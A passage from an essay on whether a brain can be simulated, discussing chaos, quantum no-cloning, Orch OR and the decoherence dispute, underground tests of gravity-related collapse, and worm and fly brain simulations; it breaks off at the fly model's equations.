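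Brains also have far more parts than a chaotic rule with one variable, so a simulation of one could run much longer before repeating itself. According to *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025), the longest cycle of one well-known chaotic rule grows with the square root of the number of values the computer can store. For a billion values this gives about 32,000 steps, the same order as the 11,050 that Boghosian and colleagues found. A simulation that tracks only ten such numbers has 10⁹⁰ possible states. If the square-root relation still holds, it could run for about 10⁴⁵ steps before repeating itself. At a million steps a second that would take 10³⁹ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Adding variables doesn't guarantee longer cycles, since ten separate doubling maps would all still go to zero. But Ah-Weng and Coveney suggest that large numbers of variables may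 explain why weather and climate models give good results even with few digits.

Highfield's conclusion therefore goes well beyond the evidence. Li (2005) had already shown in *When Chaos Meets Computers* that the doubling map and a relative of it fail on digital computers, and warned that the result does not carry over directly to most chaotic systems. When the 2019 study came out, the University of Amsterdam (2019), where Coveney holds a post, said that more research was needed on how much the problem affects everyday simulations. The study is a good reason to check a brain simulation's statistics, and to prefer many short runs to one very long one. In one of Ah-Weng and Coveney's tests, the averages were most accurate after 95 steps and eventually became about two hundred times less accurate.

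### A brain would not repeat itself either

Requiring a simulation to make every choice a man made would hold it to a standard that his own brain doesn't meet. If his brain were returned to exactly the state it was in at eight o'clock this morning, different atoms would decay and different channels in his neurons would open by chance. He might then ask for coffee, though he asked for tea the first time.

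Sandberg and Bostrom draw the same distinction more formally. Under a strict definition, one system simulates another if their states stay within a fixed distance of each other when they start in nearly the same state and receive the same inputs. No simulation of a chaotic brain could meet this definition, so they suggest a looser one, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The simulation then goes through a sequence of states that the brain itself might have gone through.

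This also answers Highfield's point that quantities in the brain vary continuously, while a computer can represent only a finite number of values. Suppose the voltage across a neuron's membrane ranges over 100 millivolts and jitters at random by a tenth of a millivolt. Only about a thousand levels are then distinguishable, and ten binary digits are enough to record them. The voltage has further digits, but the jitter keeps changing them, so they can't store lasting information, and a program can replace them with random digits. Turing reached a similar view in 1950. In a passage that *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* quotes, he granted that a machine with discrete states must differ from a continuous one, but said that a questioner trying to tell a computer from a person could not take advantage of the difference.

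An error smaller than the noise can still build up if it is always in the same direction. Over 10,000 steps, random errors of size 1 partly cancel and typically add up to about 100. A steady error of only 0.01 per step also adds up to 100. A model that made synapses strengthen slightly too fast might talk like the man for an hour but have a different character after a simulated year, unless something in the brain normally corrects their strength. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard is about right for short runs, but for long ones the model's errors must also average out to almost zero.

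Chaos is less of a problem for a calculation that follows the entire quantum state, because errors in the starting amplitudes don't grow under the Schrödinger equation. Chaos would instead appear as probability spreading from one starting state over many different things the man might say. Such a calculation is far too slow to carry out for a brain, but in principle the odds can be calculated despite chaos.

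### Testing the odds

In his 2016 reply to Penrose, *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson describes a convincing way to show that a person is predictable. Someone asks you to write a paper, and when you finish, they open a sealed envelope containing the same paper, word for word. If quantum events make this impossible, they instead show you a program that draws papers from the same probability distribution as you do. Aaronson admits that checking such a program "could get technical".

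A morning happens only once, so it can't be rerun to check the simulation's probabilities. If the simulation gives the man a 70% chance of asking for tea and he asks for coffee, that estimate may still have been right. Testers would have to collect many predictions of different things and check whether those given a 70% chance came true about 70% of the time. Telling 70% from 65% with reasonable confidence takes about 340 such predictions.

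Passing this test is not enough, because a program that used only the fact that the man drinks tea on seven mornings in ten would pass it too. Testers should also reward confident predictions when they are right. A common method scores each prediction as log p, where p is the probability it assigned to what actually happened. A simulation that takes account of the man's bad night and gives coffee a 95% chance will score better, if it is usually right, than one that always gives coffee 30%. If no other program could beat the simulation's score over thousands of predictions, whatever information about his brain that program used, the simulation would very probably have the right odds.

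Sandberg and Bostrom propose easier targets. One is a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the man well can't tell his answers from the simulation's. Another requires only that the simulation's activity resemble his brain's activity more closely than any other brain's does. A simulation could meet either target and still get the odds of his choices clearly wrong, since friends would hardly notice if it chose tea 60% of the time when he would choose it 70% of the time.

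Even a simulation with a perfect score might not reveal what the man would have chosen on a particular occasion. Suppose he dies, and his widow asks the simulation whether he would have sold the house. It gives her one answer, drawn at random with the right odds. She could run it a hundred times from the same start, and ninety-five yeses would give her a fairly clear answer. If it said yes in only fifty runs, there may be nothing more to find out, because the state of his brain had not determined the choice either. Had he lived, he and the simulation would have begun to form different memories as soon as they made different choices, though the simulation's choices would still have been ones he could have made.

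### Aaronson's challenge

All this assumes that someone could learn enough about the man's brain to calculate his odds. Aaronson has asked whether the laws of physics might make that impossible. He builds on the no-cloning theorem of quantum theory, according to which no machine can copy an arbitrary, unknown quantum state.

The proof is short. Suppose a machine could copy the spin of any electron. If it received an electron with spin up it would produce two with spin up, and likewise for down. The Schrödinger equation acts on each part of a combined state separately. So if the machine received a spin with amplitude *a* for up and *b* for down, it would have to produce

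*a* (up, up) + *b* (down, down).

Two independent copies of the original would instead have the state

*a*² (up, up) + *ab* (up, down) + *ab* (down, up) + *b*² (down, down).

These are the same only if *a* or *b* is zero, so the machine fails for every other spin. Measuring the spin first doesn't help, because a measurement gives one result, up or down, and destroys the information about *a* and *b*. The theorem does not prevent anyone from copying a book or a map of a brain's synapses, since people can read these without disturbing them.

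Whether the no-cloning theorem prevents anyone from copying a person depends on whether the brain has what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". This would be a set of large-scale features that encode everything relevant to memory and thought, and that work like a digital computation. Quantum details could affect these features only as a source of random numbers with known probabilities. If the brain has such a layer, a scanner could in principle copy it, and the copy would have the same probability of behaving in any given way as the original. If it has no such layer, any copy the theorem allows would leave out something that affects behaviour.

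A program can make random draws, so ordinary quantum randomness would not make a person impossible to copy. Aaronson's argument therefore depends on events whose probabilities nobody could ever know. He calls this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and imagines that it comes from "freebits". A freebit is a two-state quantum system that has come down from the early universe without passing through anything that an observer could have measured. A photon in such a state might hit an electron in someone's brain and slightly shift a few molecules beside a sodium channel. If that opened the channel and made the neuron fire, the effect could spread to other neurons and change a decision, such as whether to take a job in another city.

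If the photon had come from a laser, an observer could have examined the laser beforehand and worked out the odds. Aaronson therefore considers photons with a longer history, those of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. He sees two problems. Hot gas released this radiation some 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so the gas might play the same role as the laser. And a person deep in a mine would be shielded from the radiation but would presumably still make choices.

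The proposal also depends on claims about the brain that experiments could test. The chain of events from photon to choice has to take something like ten seconds, because if it took a year it could hardly count as part of the choice. The photon must also have no other effects that an observer could measure to predict the person's behaviour without touching the brain.

Aaronson's argument does not need a non-computable law. In his reply to Penrose, he accepts the physical Church–Turing thesis and says that with "a big enough computer and the relevant initial conditions" he could simulate a brain atom by atom. If freebits exist, though, nobody could obtain those initial conditions. This is a better-founded version of Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about measuring the starting state, because no future technology could overcome it. Like theirs, it does not refute premise 4.

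The no-cloning theorem allows a quantum state to be moved. Physicists can do this by quantum teleportation, which always destroys the original state. In principle, then, someone could move the state of a woman's brain, including its freebits, into a quantum computer, which could continue from there with the right probabilities. Because her original brain state would be gone, nobody could check the computer's choices against hers.

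Aaronson says he is sceptical of the freebit picture, and offers it as the best account he can give to someone who wants people to be uncopyable. It requires freebits to reach the brain, affect choices quickly and leave no other trace, and nobody has shown that any of this happens. Even if the picture is right, a copy of the woman would still speak like her and remember her childhood, and would have the wrong odds only for finely balanced choices. A person's language, memories and habits survive for decades in warm, constantly moving tissue, so the brain must store them in a form sturdy enough for a scanner to measure without running into quantum limits.

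### Levels of detail

Even if a simulation only has to get the probabilities right, its builder still has to decide what to include. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for brain simulation, adapted from a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala.

| Level | What the simulation keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
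| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual firings and the changing state of each synapse |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of signalling chemicals and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | How proteins are joined together |
| 9 | Where those protein complexes are in the cell |
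| 10 | The positions and random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Each level from 5 to 10 includes the level above it in the table and adds more detail. Simulations at levels further down the table need much more computing power but less biological insight. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the limits of quantum measurement to prevent anyone from scanning a brain in enough detail for level 11.

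People who hope to simulate a brain without tracking every molecule are relying on scale separation. A system has scale separation if someone can predict its large-scale behaviour without following its small-scale parts. In a laser, countless atoms interact with light, yet physicists can simulate the beam accurately from a few large-scale quantities. Similarly, people can predict what a computer program will do without following the electrons in the transistors. If the brain has a similar separation at some level above the molecules, a simulation that starts from that level will give the right probabilities for the brain's behaviour.

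Turbulence has no such gap between scales. Large eddies in a fluid break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, and what happens at each size affects the others. In the brain, very small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour. In one experiment, stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed.

Neither example shows that a simulation must include molecules. Engineers calculate turbulent flow by treating the fluid as continuous, with a density and velocity at each point. This works because even the smallest eddies are much larger than molecules. The experiment counts against level 3, which may average away the effect of a single neuron, but a level 4 model includes every firing of every neuron, so it could reproduce the result. A disturbance can also change one decision without changing the probability of each choice. If molecules push a neuron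 towards firing as often as they push it away from firing, the simulation can replace their effects with random draws.

The best evidence that a simulation could leave out individual molecules is that neurons replace most of their proteins within days or weeks, yet people remember their childhoods. Memory must therefore depend on an arrangement that persists as its molecules are replaced. But averages can mislead when there are few molecules. A chance fluctuation among N independent molecules is typically about 1/√N of the total. With a million molecules that is 0.1%, but a synapse may have only fifty receptors of a given kind, and then it is about 14%. A model that used only average concentrations would make such a synapse far too reliable. It would need added noise, and researchers would have to measure how much.

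Sandberg and Bostrom polled the experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and most expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two were more optimistic about abstract models, and two thought that parts of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Fiala thought that capturing what is particular to one brain would take at least level 4, and probably level 6 or below. Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide is a reason to take level 6 seriously, because a model of the synapses alone would leave out the gas. These are informed guesses by a small group, and nobody has shown that any level is sufficient.

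Sandberg and Bostrom say whole brain emulation would not be feasible if the brain had no scale separation at all. That would rule out emulation in practice, but it would not refute premise 4. Researchers can look for scale separation by modelling the same small piece of tissue at two neighbouring levels and comparing both models with recordings of the real tissue. When a further level of detail no longer improves the predicted odds, the model is detailed enough for that tissue and that length of time. The level needed may well change with the length of time. Level 5 might be enough for a minute of conversation, while a year of learning, for which neurons have to make new proteins, might need level 7.

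## Whether the brain uses quantum effects beyond a computer's reach

Even the most detailed simulation on Sandberg and Bostrom's list, which follows quantum interactions between molecules, assumes that quantum theory is correct. But in Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017), Penrose says that thinking must depend not only on quantum mechanics but also on the point "where it goes wrong". He and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, have developed this idea into orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, the most detailed proposal for new physics in the brain.

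Orch OR combines three claims that people often run together. They have very different consequences for a simulation.

| Claim | What a simulation would need if it is true |
|---|---|
| Long-lasting quantum effects in neurons play a part in thinking | A calculation that follows the quantum state, which is very slow but possible |
| Gravity makes quantum superpositions collapse | An extra rule for when they collapse, and random draws for the outcomes |
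| The outcomes of collapse are not computable, even with random draws | Something that no computer can do |

Gravity-related collapse would be new physics, so it would make premise 2 false. But only non-computable outcomes would stop a simulation from behaving like the brain.

### How Orch OR works

A microtubule is a hollow cylinder about 25 nanometres wide, with walls made of a protein called tubulin. Microtubules give cells their shape and act as tracks along which other proteins carry cargo. A neuron contains about a billion tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) describe roughly the following process in *Consciousness in the universe*.

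1. A tubulin has two possible states, which differ in how electric charge is arranged inside it. It can also be in a superposition of both.
2. Neighbouring tubulins affect one another, so a microtubule can carry out a quantum computation while the neuron combines its incoming signals.
3. Tubulins in many microtubules, and in many neurons, become entangled, which means that they share a single quantum state.
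4. The alternatives in this superposition place mass in slightly different positions. When the gravitational difference between them is large enough, the superposition collapses to one alternative.
5. The collapse is a moment of consciousness, and the alternative it selects influences whether neurons fire.

The superposition has to stay isolated until it collapses. If it becomes entangled with its surroundings, the surroundings will add a random element to the outcome. Hameroff and Penrose concede that this randomness would completely mask any non-computable influence, and that nobody could then distinguish the process from ordinary collapse.

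They cite recordings from the brains of awake animals as evidence that the usual account of neurons leaves something out. The voltage at which a neuron fired varied from one firing to the next by more than the standard equations for neurons predict. This is a good reason to distrust those equations, but they are a simplified model that leaves out most of the cell's chemistry, so the mismatch doesn't show that the atoms in the neurons disobeyed any known law.

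### A worked collapse time

The average time before collapse is

τ ≈ ħ/E_G,

where ħ is the constant from the Schrödinger equation and E_G measures how much the alternatives differ gravitationally. If δρ is the difference between their mass densities at each point, then, apart from a numerical factor that varies between authors,

E_G = (G/2) ∬ δρ(r) δρ(r′)/|r − r′| d³r d³r′,

where G is Newton's gravitational constant. For an object that is in two places at once, this is roughly the energy needed to pull two copies of it apart against their gravity.

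Most of a tubulin's mass is in its atomic nuclei. To estimate E_G, Hameroff and Penrose treated these as carbon nuclei, each displaced by about its own radius of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. A carbon nucleus has a mass *m* of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so if *a* is its radius, it contributes about

Gm²/a ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷ joules.

A tubulin has the mass of about 9,000 carbon nuclei, which gives it an E_G of about 10⁻⁴³ joules. Dividing ħ, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, by this energy gives a collapse time of 10⁹ seconds, or about thirty years. Hameroff and Penrose's figures imply about half that, 5 × 10⁸ seconds.

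The energies of separate tubulins add up, so a larger superposition collapses sooner. Hameroff and Penrose originally chose a collapse time of 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second that is associated with consciousness. This requires

5 × 10⁸ / 0.025 = 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins.

If one tubulin in a thousand takes part, the participating tubulins are spread over about 20,000 neurons. The formula gives only an average time to collapse, like the half-life of a radioactive atom. In the theory's present form, the exact moment of collapse is random.

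Later versions of the theory allow much faster collapses. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes one with a collapse every ten-millionth of a second. The superposition then has to last only that long, but it must include about 10¹⁵ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubules vibrating at slightly different rates produce slow beats, as two strings slightly out of tune do, and that these beats would connect the fast collapses to the brain's much slower rhythms.

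### The dispute about decoherence

A superposition is fragile because information about it can leak into its surroundings. Suppose a tiny grain in a jar of water is in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to hit it bounces off differently depending on where the grain is. From then on, the grain behaves as if it were in one place or the other, with ordinary probabilities. This loss of quantum effects, called decoherence, follows from standard quantum theory.

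In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly decoherence would happen in a brain. He first considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions would each be on both sides of the cell membrane at once, and collisions with other ions and water molecules would destroy the superposition within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Supporters of Orch OR accept this, because their theory doesn't put whole neurons in such superpositions.

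Tegmark's estimate for microtubules is more controversial. He imagined an electrical disturbance that travels along a microtubule and is in two places at once. A nearby ion would feel a different force from each place, which would destroy the superposition after a time of about

τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s).

Here *a* is the distance to the ion, *m* and *q* are the ion's mass and charge, T is the temperature, and *k* and ε₀ are physical constants. The disturbance carries N units of charge, and *s* is the distance between its two positions. If N is about 1,000 and *s* is 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, the result is about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

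In 2002, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had calculated the decoherence of something that isn't in their theory, and they changed several of his assumptions.

| | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | An electrical disturbance in two places | A tubulin in two shapes |
| Distance between the alternatives | At least 24 nanometres | About the width of an atomic nucleus, ten million times less |
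| How it affects nearby ions | Through a net charge | Through a dipole, a separation of positive and negative charge |
| Weakening of electrical forces by the surroundings | None | By a factor of 10 |
| Decoherence time | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |

They raised their estimate to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds by assuming that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin keep stray ions away from the microtubules.

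Hagan and colleagues were right that Tegmark's superposition was not the one in Orch OR, and the smaller distance accounts for most of the disagreement. But their calculation uses the dipole of a single tubulin, and a collapse after 25 milliseconds needs 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in one superposition. Each tubulin has ions nearby that could reveal which state it is in. If those ions act independently, the decoherence time is divided by the square root of the number of tubulins, about 140,000. That reduces even the most favourable estimate from a tenth of a second to less than a microsecond.

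They also pointed out that Tegmark's formula gives shorter decoherence times at lower temperatures, although physicists cool quantum computers to protect their quantum states. According to *Quantum Models of Mind*, the formula is for ions jostling at body temperature, so a wrong answer near absolute zero doesn't show that it is wrong for a brain.

Another of Tegmark's arguments applies to any quantum theory of thinking. Even if part of the brain could maintain a superposition for a long time, it would have to communicate with neurons to affect thought, and the neurons would destroy the superposition. Orch OR has a reasonable answer, because it needs the superposition to stay isolated only until it collapses. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the gel forms during the quantum computation and then liquefies to let the result out. Actin gels do form and dissolve quickly in neurons, but nobody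 has shown that they keep a quantum state isolated.

If decoherence is as fast as Tegmark calculated, a simulation can treat the microtubules as ordinary molecular machinery with some random noise. If it is slow, the simulation must track their quantum states, which a Turing machine can do given enough time.

### Looking for collapse underground

Experimenters have tested gravity-related collapse by looking for the radiation it should produce. They used Lajos Diósi's version of the theory, which has the same formula for the collapse time and also an equation for how collapse happens. In his equation, collapse constantly gives particles small random pushes. Charged particles emit radiation when pushed, so all ordinary matter should emit very faint X-rays and gamma rays.

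The intensity of the predicted radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, where R₀ is the distance over which the theory spreads a particle's mass. The theory must spread the mass because if it were concentrated at a point, E_G would be infinite and any superposition would collapse at once. Diósi treats R₀ as an unknown that experiments have to measure, while in Penrose's approach it is the quantum spread in the position of the nucleus.

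Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead blocks almost all cosmic rays. They collected data for about 62 days with a germanium detector shielded by copper and lead. In germanium cooled with liquid nitrogen, the spread of a nucleus is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. If R₀ had that value, the detector should have recorded more than 100,000 extra photons in the energy range they studied. It recorded 576 in total, and they expected 506 from their simulation of known radioactive sources. They concluded, with 95% probability, that R₀ is greater than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times the spread of the nucleus.

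Later experiments raised the limit. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, used several tonnes of liquid xenon in a dark matter detector, also at Gran Sasso, and found no significant excess of lower-energy X-rays. Their result requires R₀ to be more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, which is larger than most atoms.

The 2021 experiment ruled out Diósi's equation combined with Penrose's way of fixing R₀, as members of the Gran Sasso team, including Diósi, explained in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, October 2026). They were correcting reports that the result had refuted gravity-related collapse altogether. The experiment didn't test the formula for the collapse time. Diósi's equation also survives if R₀ is large enough, and versions in which the random pushes are weaker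 at high frequencies might survive too. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) describes another model of gravity-related collapse, which predicts no radiation.

Penrose has no equation for how collapse happens, and he denies that it produces radiation. According to McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, Penrose's explanation is that collapse acts backwards in time, so that the particle was in roughly its final place all along rather than being suddenly pushed there. McQueen finds this interesting but notes that it lacks exact mathematics. Until Penrose supplies some, experimenters have little to test except the collapse time.

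The experiments still pose a problem for Orch OR. A larger R₀ makes collapse slower, so more tubulins must take part for collapse to happen in 25 milliseconds. Under Diósi's equation, with an R₀ that the Gran Sasso result allows, collapse in that time would require 4 × 10²³ tubulins in 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, millions of times as many neurons as a brain has. McQueen correctly replies that Hameroff and Penrose never held this version of the theory.

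But Hameroff and Penrose's own version has a similar difficulty. The figure of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins is based on the assumption that each nucleus's mass is confined within the nucleus's own radius. They acknowledge that the position of each nucleus is considerably more spread out in most materials. The number of tubulins needed increases with the cube of this spread. If the spread in tubulin is the same as in cold germanium, a 25-millisecond collapse takes about 3 × 10²⁰ tubulins, more than the whole brain contains. Fewer tubulins would be needed if the nuclei moved further, but then decoherence would be faster.

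To test the formula directly, physicists would have to put a fairly heavy object in two places at once and time its collapse. Penrose and colleagues proposed using a mirror with a mass of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, which should collapse after 2 to 13 milliseconds. By 2021, experimenters had put molecules in two places at once over distances of hundreds of nanometres, but the molecules had masses of about 10⁻²³ kilograms, a hundred billion times lighter than the mirror. Curceanu and colleagues say a direct test still needs better laboratory techniques. If the mirror collapsed in the predicted time and its final positions were random, programmers could add the formula to a brain simulation and pick the outcomes at random.

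### Light and anaesthetics in microtubules

Other experiments have looked for quantum effects in microtubules themselves. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of the energy as light. Ma and Wang describe a study in which this energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule in about 10⁻⁸ seconds, which is hard to explain if the energy hops at random between molecules. The anaesthetics isoflurane and etomidate shortened the distance. Another group reported that tens of thousands of tryptophans in large networks of microtubules emit light together, more strongly than they would separately, an effect called superradiance.

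These results are evidence of quantum effects in microtubules, but most come from preparations outside a living brain. The energy also lasted less than a millionth of the 25 milliseconds proposed in the original version of Orch OR. Excited electrons carry this energy and weigh very little, whereas Orch OR's gravitational threshold for collapse depends on moving nuclei. Standard quantum theory explains superradiance without any new law of collapse.

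Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan has reported that microtubules conduct electricity unusually well at certain frequencies, and that changing these vibrations in cultured neurons affects their firing. Hameroff and Penrose regard the group's early results as clear evidence for quantum states at brain temperature. Resonance alone doesn't show this, because classical objects such as guitar strings also resonate. Ma and Wang say other researchers still need to show that the effects are stable and reproducible, and that they meet the quantum conditions of Orch OR in an intact brain.

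Anaesthetics provide a more direct link to consciousness. If they work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that makes microtubules more stable should make animals harder to anaesthetise. Researchers gave rats such a drug, epothilone B, before exposing them to isoflurane. The treated rats took longer to lose the ability to turn themselves over, which the researchers used as the sign of unconsciousness. A study of mice with other microtubule drugs found broadly similar effects. Surgical patients who had previously received taxanes, a type of chemotherapy that also acts on microtubules, responded differently to inhaled anaesthetics.

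These studies suggest that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules, but not that they do so by disturbing a quantum state. Microtubules carry supplies to synapses and support the shape of neurons, and epothilone B could affect anaesthesia by changing either of these. The studies are therefore a reason to include microtubules in a brain simulation. To support Orch OR, researchers would need to find a quantum signal in a living animal's microtubules and show that it weakens in step with consciousness as the dose of anaesthetic increases.

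The neuroscientist Michael Wiest drew a stronger conclusion in a 2025 review defending Orch OR, arguing that entanglement could explain why experience is unified even though separate neurons process sights and sounds. On his account, a single entangled state corresponds to a single experience, and consciousness affects what the brain does. Ma and Wang call this an important step but object that it relies on substantial metaphysical assumptions. It also presupposes entanglement between neurons. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, which aims to strengthen Orch OR, acknowledges that nobody has proved such entanglement exists. Another review, *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, finds no demonstration that microtubules process quantum information in a living brain.

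### Fisher's nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a quantum theory of the brain that needs no new physics. He looked for something in the brain that decoherence would affect only slowly, and chose the spins of phosphorus nuclei, which interact weakly with their surroundings. Phosphorus is common in cells as part of phosphate.

Fisher suggests that phosphates join with calcium to form clusters called Posner molecules, each with nine calcium ions and six phosphates. The phosphorus spins in one cluster could be entangled with those in another. If the two clusters drift into different neurons and later break up, they might release their calcium at the same moment. Calcium triggers the release of neurotransmitters, so the neurons would signal in a coordinated way even if they were far apart.

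He predicted that the spins would stay coherent for seconds or minutes. Later calculations, which assumed less symmetrical clusters and included magnetic forces inside them, gave much shorter times. Nobody has observed entangled spins in a Posner molecule. One experiment tested the idea by comparing calcium-43, whose nucleus has spin, with calcium-40, whose nucleus has none. Lowering calcium in the brains of mice deepened their anaesthesia, and injecting either form reversed the effect. The researchers found no significant difference between the two forms, though one would expect a difference if nuclear spins mattered.

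On the other hand, xenon isotopes with different nuclear spins differ in strength as anaesthetics, and lithium isotopes have had different effects on animals. Ordinary quantum chemistry might explain these results without Posner molecules, because the spins of electrons and nuclei can change the rates of some reactions.

If Fisher is right, a simulation would have to keep track of nuclear spins, which most brain models ignore. It would have to calculate the joint state of the entangled clusters and draw the results for both neurons together, because separate random draws would lose the link between them. That could take an ordinary computer an enormous time, but it would involve only known physical laws. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that whether a quantum brain is beyond digital computation depends on whether quantum computation counts as digital. The answer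 doesn't matter for behaviour, since a Turing machine can calculate the same probabilities.

### Testing for non-computability

No experiment so far supports non-computable collapse, and Orch OR has no law that describes it. When Nautilus asked Penrose about free will, he said the choices made in collapse look random at this stage. He had also considered that the universe might be deterministic but not computable, and he thought conscious understanding probably involves something deeper still.

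For Penrose to be right, the brain must produce outcomes whose odds no program could match, even with a random source. Randomness alone is not enough. Almost certainly no program could print the exact results of an endless series of coin tosses, but a simulation only has to get the odds right.

No finite record of collapses in a brain could prove that their outcomes were non-computable. Suppose a laboratory recorded a million collapses in a mathematician's brain while she thought about a million different Turing machines, and the result was 1 whenever the machine halted and 0 whenever it ran for ever. A program with those million digits stored in it could print the same record, and a longer record would only require a longer program. Aaronson and Maudlin pointed out that the same is true of anything a person says or does in a lifetime.

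The record would also be hard to check. The laboratory can confirm that a machine halts by running it for long enough. To confirm that a machine never halts, it would need a proof, which a computer could also find by searching. So the experimenters could check only answers that some program could also reach. A finite record can't prove the opposite either, since a rule that has worked a million times may fail the next time.

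Scientists don't usually demand proof of this kind, and indirect evidence could still persuade them. They could first look for departures from the Born rule, the standard formula for the probabilities of outcomes. If collapse helps the mathematician recognise true statements, it must favour the brain states that lead to correct answers. Those states would occur more often than the Born rule predicts, as under the altered collapse rule that Carroll describes. With enough repetitions, experimenters could detect the difference. If they never found one, even when they compared the outcomes with the problem she was working on, a simulation could replace collapse with random draws and work just as well.

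A departure from the Born rule would refute premise 2, but the new rule might still be computable. To argue that it wasn't, physicists would need an exact theory that had passed tests in cases where they could calculate its predictions, and a mathematical proof that the theory had non-computable consequences under the conditions inside a brain. It would be reasonable to believe the theory if every proposed computable alternative fitted the data less well or looked much more contrived.

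Hameroff and Penrose suggest an experiment with a cube of crystal ten micrometres wide, held in two positions at once, about the width of a nucleus apart. By their formula, it should collapse into one position within seconds or minutes. Their theory doesn't yet predict any non-random pattern in which position it ends up in, so even a collapse at the predicted time would not be evidence of non-computability.

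## What brain simulations have reproduced so far

Researchers have simulated much of the nervous systems of a worm and a fruit fly, and parts of the brains of fish and mice. These simulations do go wrong, as any simulation built only on known physics eventually would if neurons depended on undiscovered physics. But the models start from neurons and their connections rather than from atoms, and they leave out a good deal of known biology, so their errors could have many causes besides new physics.

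### The worm

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. It was the first complete connectome of any animal and took fifteen years to make. It contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and 600 gap junctions, where electric current passes directly between two cells. Forty years later, nobody has derived the worm's full behaviour from the connectome.

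*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why a map of the worm's connections is not enough to simulate its brain. A connectome shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds to its inputs, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's cells. The original map also combined pieces of five different worms, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Some signals bypass the synapses, because the worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift from one neuron to others it doesn't touch. Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. They found that signals often travelled differently than expected from the map, because of signalling outside the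 synapses.

Landgrebe and Smith expect this kind of trouble in any model of a living thing, but biologists could in principle measure every item on the list.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that could crawl, but its body sent no information back to its neurons. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added this feedback. It simulates 136 neurons, each divided into many small compartments with 14 types of ion channel. Its soft body has 96 muscles and moves through a simple simulated fluid. The simulated worm senses a chemical and moves towards it in a zigzag, as real worms do.

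The builders checked five of their model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and estimated the rest from groups of similar neurons. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the simulated neurons' activity roughly matched those between real neurons. On a scale from −1 to 1, the simulated correlations were typically off by about 0.28 (a mean squared error of 0.076). Since the builders tuned the synapses to get this match, it isn't an independent test of the model. Deleting the simulated connections impaired forward movement, so the wiring matters in the model, but this doesn't show that a real worm would respond the same way. The model also leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, all of its neuropeptides, and most of what worms do, including learning and sleeping.

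Other researchers train artificial neural networks on recordings of worm neurons instead of modeling the biology. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Doubling the data cut the error by about 36%. From this trend, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

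Worms also switch between crawling forwards and backwards at seemingly random moments. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* reviews earlier models of this switching. One makes the switches truly random, while another produces realistic statistics from chaotic equations that involve no chance. Either would be enough for a simulation that only has to match the statistics, but since both do so, matching them doesn't reveal what causes the switches.

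### A fly brain with one free parameter

The fruit fly's central brain has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned its connectome into a simulation by using the same simple equations for every neuron:

τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g,

τₛ dg/dt = −g.

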